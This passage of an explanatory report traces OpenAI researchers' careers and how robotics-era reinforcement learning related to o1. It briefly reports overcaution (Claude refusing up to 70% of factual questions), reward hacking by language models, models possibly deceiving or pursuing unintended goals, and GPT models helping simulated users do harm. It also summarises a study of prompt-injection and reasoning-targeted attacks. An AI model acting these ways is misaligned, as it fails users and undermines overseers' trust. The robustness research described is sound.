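It is unclear whether Weng is in charge of the work on recursive self-improvement. The Next Web and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) both reported, citing The Information, that she would "work on" the subject. An anonymous page, 0dev's *Lilian Weng Rejoins OpenAI to Lead Recursive Self-Improvement AI Team*, claimed that she would lead a new team. The first version has much better support. Neither version describes the job as a safety post, though her experience would be relevant if AI systems do more to design their successors. OpenAI treats the subject as important. Willison (2026) noted that it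 published two pieces about it on 6 September, one by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

### Zaremba and AI resilience

Zaremba's path after Codex is less well documented. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, credits him with starting two teams, one that shapes the personality of OpenAI's models and one that worked on what became its reasoning models.

In January 2025 he was the first author of a paper on whether reasoning models resist attacks better when they think for longer. He and his colleagues varied how much computing power o1-preview and o1-mini used for reasoning, without training them to resist these attacks. In some tests an attacker tried to force a particular wrong answer to a sum, and in others the attacker hid instructions in a web page or tried to extract forbidden advice. More reasoning usually made the attacks less successful, in many cases cutting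 the success rate to nearly zero. It helped less with some requests for forbidden advice, where an attacker could exploit ambiguity in the rules. Attackers could also target the reasoning itself, for instance by getting a model to think less.

That summer OpenAI and its rival Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and Zaremba spoke publicly about the exchange for OpenAI. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help simulated users do harm.

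In March 2026 Zaremba became head of AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation. Altman wrote that the world should broaden its idea of safety to include "a resilience-style approach", as Business Today (2026) reported.

Zaremba set out the case that June in *Resilience in the age of AI*. He wrote that OpenAI's early team had thought making AI benefit society mainly meant solving alignment, the technical problem of getting models to do what people intend. He still considers alignment critical but now sees it as only part of the task. Electricity caused fires and electrocutions before insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing and industry standards such as the National Electrical Code made it safe. He argues that AI needs similar layers of protection, and needs them sooner, because it is developing over years instead of decades. He told Heath that even if OpenAI made the safest models,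 people could still lose their jobs.

The programme began with four areas:

- **Biology:** defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning.
- **Cybersecurity:** help for important organisations that can't afford to defend themselves against attackers who use AI.
- **Model safety:** independent testing and research on alignment.
- **Young people:** independent research on how AI affects their development and relationships.

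Cybersecurity was not among the initial areas that Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, had listed in March.

Most of the published figures for the Foundation's spending cover several programmes. It has promised $25 billion for resilience and curing diseases together, but hasn't said how it will divide the money. It also expected to spend at least $1 billion across all its work in the year from March 2026. The clearest figure for resilience alone is the $130 million in grants that Zaremba said the Foundation was finalising in June. By December it had approved $1 billion in total over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (凤凰网, 2026). Its giving had grown rapidly from $7.6 million in 2024 (Almeida, *OpenAI Foundation Just Pledged $1 Billion in Grants*, 2026) and about $41 million in 2025.

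To Heath, the word "resilience" implies that Zaremba and OpenAI are content to present the advance of AI as inevitable, something society has to withstand. Zaremba's remark to him that "there is no way to align fire" is easy to read that way. Zaremba's comparison of AI to fire and electricity also has a weakness. He warns in his own essay that models could deceive people or pursue goals their designers didn't intend, and fire and electricity can do neither. Better defences elsewhere in society might limit the damage from such a model, but they wouldn't make it trustworthy. Zaremba's decision to fund model safety as well partly answers this objection.

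The Foundation's wealth also creates a conflict of interest. Its assets were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Almost all of that was OpenAI shares or rights to them, so Zaremba's programme depends on the success of a company whose products it may need to criticise. Grants to independent testers would reduce this conflict only if the testers were free to publish findings that hurt OpenAI.

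## Did experience in scaling reinforcement learning carry over to language models?

Two senior members of the old robotics team have said that its work helped other projects. When Wojciech Zaremba announced the team's closure on Gradient Dissent in 2021, he said that robotics had given OpenAI "plenty of insights for other projects". Bob McGrew, who later became head of research, said in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, a 2025 podcast interview, that some of the team's ideas "later played into large language models". Neither said which ideas. What carried over may have included algorithms and software, ways of designing training tasks, and what the researchers themselves had learned, but the record is clearest about where the researchers went.

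### PPO and Rapid

OpenAI trained the robot hand with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Adjusting a program several times using the same batch of attempts requires less data, but it can change the program so much that its performance collapses.

PPO limits the change by choosing adjustments that make the average of this quantity as large as possible:

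min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

Here r is the current probability of an action divided by its probability when the program took it. A, the advantage, is an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and Schulman and colleagues suggested 0.2 for ε.

Suppose an action has an advantage of 2 and has become 1.5 times as likely. Without clipping, it would contribute 1.5 × 2 = 3. Clipping lowers the ratio r from 1.5 to 1.2, which gives 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, and PPO uses the smaller number. Making the action even more likely would not increase this value. If the advantage were −2, the smaller number would be the unclipped −3, so PPO would apply the full penalty for making the action more likely.

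Schulman and colleagues tested PPO with and without clipping, its limit on policy changes, on seven simulated robot tasks. They scored random behaviour as 0 and the best result as 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without any limit. None of the paper's five authors appears on OpenAI's robot-hand papers, so the roboticists were using an algorithm developed by their colleagues.

They also borrowed the software that ran it. Rapid, OpenAI's system for spreading RL across many machines, trained OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described how it worked:

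1. Machines with ordinary processors ran many games at once, mostly with the latest version of the program playing against itself.
2. A pool of graphics processors ran the neural network that chose the moves.
3. A second pool, with up to 1,536 graphics processors, used the recorded games to calculate improvements to the network. Each update drew on as many as 2.9 million time steps of play.
4. After every 32 updates, this second pool published a new version of the network for use in later games.

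In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) taught the hand to turn a block using the same implementation of PPO as OpenAI Five, "without any modifications". Instead of games, they ran simulated hands on 384 machines, which produced about two years of experience per hour. The Rubik's Cube project also used Rapid. Akkaya and colleagues report that it trained on 13,000 years of experience, compared with about 40,000 for OpenAI Five.

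The main lesson about scale came at least as much from Dota as from the robots. Zaremba recalled that before the Dota project, some people at OpenAI had thought reinforcement learning might be a dead end. The big surprise was how well existing methods worked once the team scaled them up.

Both projects also gave researchers practice in continuing a training run for months while they changed it. Berner and colleagues performed more than twenty "surgeries", which transferred a trained network's skill into a modified one. The robotics team trained new networks to imitate old ones. This experience could help with any large model, but it is not clear that OpenAI used Rapid or these techniques to train language models.

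PPO itself did reach language models, through RLHF, and OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT. The reward model that scores the answers makes mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit them by writing strange text that scores well. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

score = reward − β log(p/p₀)

Here p is the probability the model in training gives the answer, p₀ is the probability the original model gives it, and β sets the size of the penalty. If the reward is 3, β is 0.5 and the answer has become four times as likely, the score is 3 − 0.5 × log 4, or about 2.3. The penalty limits how far the model drifts from the original over the whole of training, whereas PPO's clipping limits the change in a single round.

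Zaremba described RLHF as safety research that began with the question of how to put human values into a model. It didn't come from the robotics team's work on the hand. He said RLHF also made models more capable, "but motivation was from safety perspective". PPO was still a reference point in January 2026, when *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* started from PPO's objective and developed a method without clipping.

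### Training tasks that get harder

The robotics team's own contribution was automatic domain randomization, which varies the simulation without requiring researchers to choose every range by hand. In the 2018 project, researchers had set the ranges themselves, letting surface friction vary from 70% to 130% of its starting value, for example, and the block's size from 95% to 105%. Tuning these ranges took a lot of work because the team had to keep checking them on the real robot.

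The automatic method began with one simulated world, based on measurements of the real hand. Each property of that world, such as friction, had a lower and an upper limit, which at first were the same. The software then repeated these steps:

1. Pick one property and set it to one of its limits.
2. Draw the other properties at random from their current ranges.
3. Count how many goals the hand reaches before the attempt ends.
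4. After enough attempts at that limit, average the results. Widen the range if the average is above a high threshold, and narrow it if the average is below a low one.

If the hand coped well with the slipperiest cube so far, later cubes could be even more slippery. Akkaya and colleagues wanted so much variety that the network couldn't memorise a solution for every world. Because the network had a memory, it could instead learn to adjust to an unfamiliar cube during an attempt, and they found clear signs that it did. The Alice and Bob programs worked on a similar principle. Plappert and colleagues credited Lilian Weng and Hyeonwoo Noh with designing and implementing that method.

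RL on code works similarly because, as Zaremba had noted, a computer can check the result. Code has an advantage over robotics because a simulated cube only approximates a real one, while a program that passes its tests in training is the same program someone would use.

Code is harder in other ways. The hand earned points for moving the cube closer to its target, but a program that fails its tests may earn none, even if it is nearly correct. Researchers can also make the hand's task harder by making the simulated cube more slippery, which is easy, whereas they have to find or create harder programming problems.

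The resemblance doesn't show that one method led to the other. OpenAI trained the 2021 Codex models without RL, and researchers from other fields also knew the value of answers that are easy to check. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, Brown, who worked on poker programs before joining OpenAI, gave the example of a Sudoku, whose solution can take a long time to find but is easy to recognise. For the capital of Bhutan, by contrast, checking an answer is as hard as coming up with one, and extra thinking doesn't help.

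### The inner monologue

In the 2021 Gradient Dissent interview, Zaremba named models that control how much computing they use as an underrated topic in machine learning. He suggested that a model could use more computing power on a problem by having an "inner monologue" while solving it. He said he would work on this if he were starting afresh.

o1, released in September 2024, does much the same thing. OpenAI (2024) describes it as trained with large-scale RL to reason using a chain of thought, meaning a series of steps written out before the answer. Zaremba's remark shows that he saw the promise of the idea three years earlier, but he didn't say it came from robotics. McGrew recalled that OpenAI was already starting to experiment with extra computing at the time of answering in 2020, and that it began developing the idea of reasoning in earnest in 2021.

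McGrew's explanation of why reasoning needed RL has more in common with robotics. Most people can't multiply two five-digit numbers instantly, but they can if they work through the steps. Written text mostly records the results of such thinking, not the steps, so a model can't learn all of them by imitation. The model "had to figure it out for itself", he said. The robotics team also had to make up for a lack of recorded examples. McGrew didn't make this comparison, but it may be one of the ideas he had in mind.

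### The people who built o1

Jerry Tworek is the most direct link between the robot hand and o1. On his homepage, he credits himself with one of the core breakthroughs that let the team transfer the Rubik's Cube skill from simulation to the real hand, though he doesn't say what it was. After Codex, his team worked on GPT-4's programming ability, and he led research on connecting ChatGPT to outside tools. He then led the team that trained language models to reason with RL. He writes that some ideas from teaching models to program could also be applied to maths problems, but he doesn't describe a similar contribution from robotics.

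Before joining OpenAI, McGrew left the data-analysis company Palantir and considered starting a robotics company. In 2016 he taught a robot to play checkers using a camera. He found the project "very fun and super cool" but a long way from being a business. He said OpenAI's robotics work had no commercial motive and was a demonstration of the power of machine learning.

He also recalled that OpenAI started a project to teach GPT-3 to code in January 2020, as soon as it saw what the model could do. That was nine months before the robotics team closed. Tworek says he started the company's research on code, so he may have left robotics around then. McGrew later led OpenAI's research through the development of o1.

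Ilge Akkaya, who had helped manage the robotics team, also worked on o1. She joined OpenAI in about 2019 and chose robotics because she thought it was the way to AGI. In the o1 interview, she said she had "been wrong several times since joining about the path to AGI."

The table below uses OpenAI's list of contributors to o1 to check how common such moves were. It covers the four groups credited with the reasoning research itself. The last column gives those who had co-written the 2018 or 2019 paper on the robot hand, or the robotics team's January 2021 paper.

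| Group | People | Authors of OpenAI's robotics papers |
|---|---:|---|
| Leadership | 7 | Jerry Tworek (overall leader), Wojciech Zaremba, Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor |
| Foundational contributors | 21 | Ilge Akkaya, Vineet Kosaraju |
| Core contributors | 47 | None |
| Other contributors | 93 | Bowen Baker, Nikolas Tezak |

Only eight of the 168 people had worked on these robotics papers, but those eight included four of the seven leaders. McGrew also appears in a separate list of executives, and Weng in lists of supporting and safety leaders.

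The figure for the leaders probably overstates the influence of robotics. Pachocki and Sidor co-wrote the first paper on the hand but neither of the later two. Both also co-wrote the Dota paper, so they could have learned about large-scale RL from that project. Excluding them, two of the seven leaders came from the robotics team. Those two may have risen because they were able researchers who had been at OpenAI for years, regardless of what they first worked on.

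Hunter Lightman, a foundational contributor, brought different experience, having spent most of his time at OpenAI trying to improve language models at maths. He became convinced by the new approach when a model outscored all the specialised systems his group had built. The model had also begun to backtrack when it was stuck and try another method, which he had doubted a language model would do.

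Brown's interest in longer thinking came from games. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, took about 30 seconds over a move, and he said that without that time it was noticeably worse than the best human players. Its method of searching through possible moves didn't work for poker, so he wanted a more general way for a model to think for longer.

### Why pre-training mattered

Brown also explained why researchers lost interest in RL and then returned to it. From about 2015 to 2019, many tried to make programs learn from scratch, and some regarded human data as an impurity. He thinks they overlooked how much a model could gain by first training on huge amounts of data. AlphaGo had begun by learning from human games. GPT-3 then succeeded without RL, and many researchers gave up on RL. Brown thinks o1 showed that RL can be very powerful when combined with this kind of initial training.

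The robot hand belonged to the earlier period, since it learned without human demonstrations. Zaremba's preference for pre-training therefore suggests that OpenAI didn't simply apply to text what had worked on robots. Language models gave RL a starting point it had lacked on robots, a model that already contained a lot of knowledge about its task. By then, several people who knew how to run RL on a large scale were also in charge of the research. Their experience probably helped, but the published accounts don't show that o1 depended on anything learned specifically from robots.

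### Tworek's departure

Tworek, who by then ran the team working on reasoning models, announced on 5 January 2026 that he was leaving OpenAI after nearly seven years. He told colleagues he wanted to explore kinds of research that were "hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. In Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), a podcast recorded a few days later, he said the company had become more conservative and that risky, pioneering work had become difficult there. He thought the same was true of large AI companies generally.

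Tworek, the former roboticist who did most to bring RL to language models, later founded Core Automation. The start-up is developing learning algorithms meant to go beyond both pre-training and RL, and alternatives to the transformer, the network design behind GPT models, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation to build the most automated*. Axios (2026) reported in August that the company was seeking up to $500 million and had hired from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Axios described its field as continual learning, in which models keep learning from new experience.

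### From language models back to robots

Ideas and technology now also flow from language models to robotics. McGrew said that people can describe a task to a robot in ordinary language, which takes much less work than specifying it in other ways, and that models trained on images help the robot interpret what it sees. Both give robots a head start on general tasks. He said his team spent years on a single problem, the Rubik's Cube, whereas the robotics company Physical Intelligence can spend months on a range of jobs, such as folding laundry and packing egg crates, because it builds on existing models.

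OpenAI has also returned to robotics. Ticong (2026), in *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push*, reported in May that the company was recruiting engineers to program and manufacture robots. It wants to start with robots that help skilled workers build infrastructure, and hopes everyone will eventually have a personal robot. In the intervening years, it invested in the robot maker 1X Technologies and worked with another, Figure AI.

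Altman says the new team grew out of OpenAI's research on simulating the world, so it seems to have come more from work on video models than from the old robotics staff. Ticong mentions Dactyl as an earlier project but doesn't name any of its researchers as members of the new team. The closest known connection is Peter Welinder, who was appointed to a hardware role in 2025.
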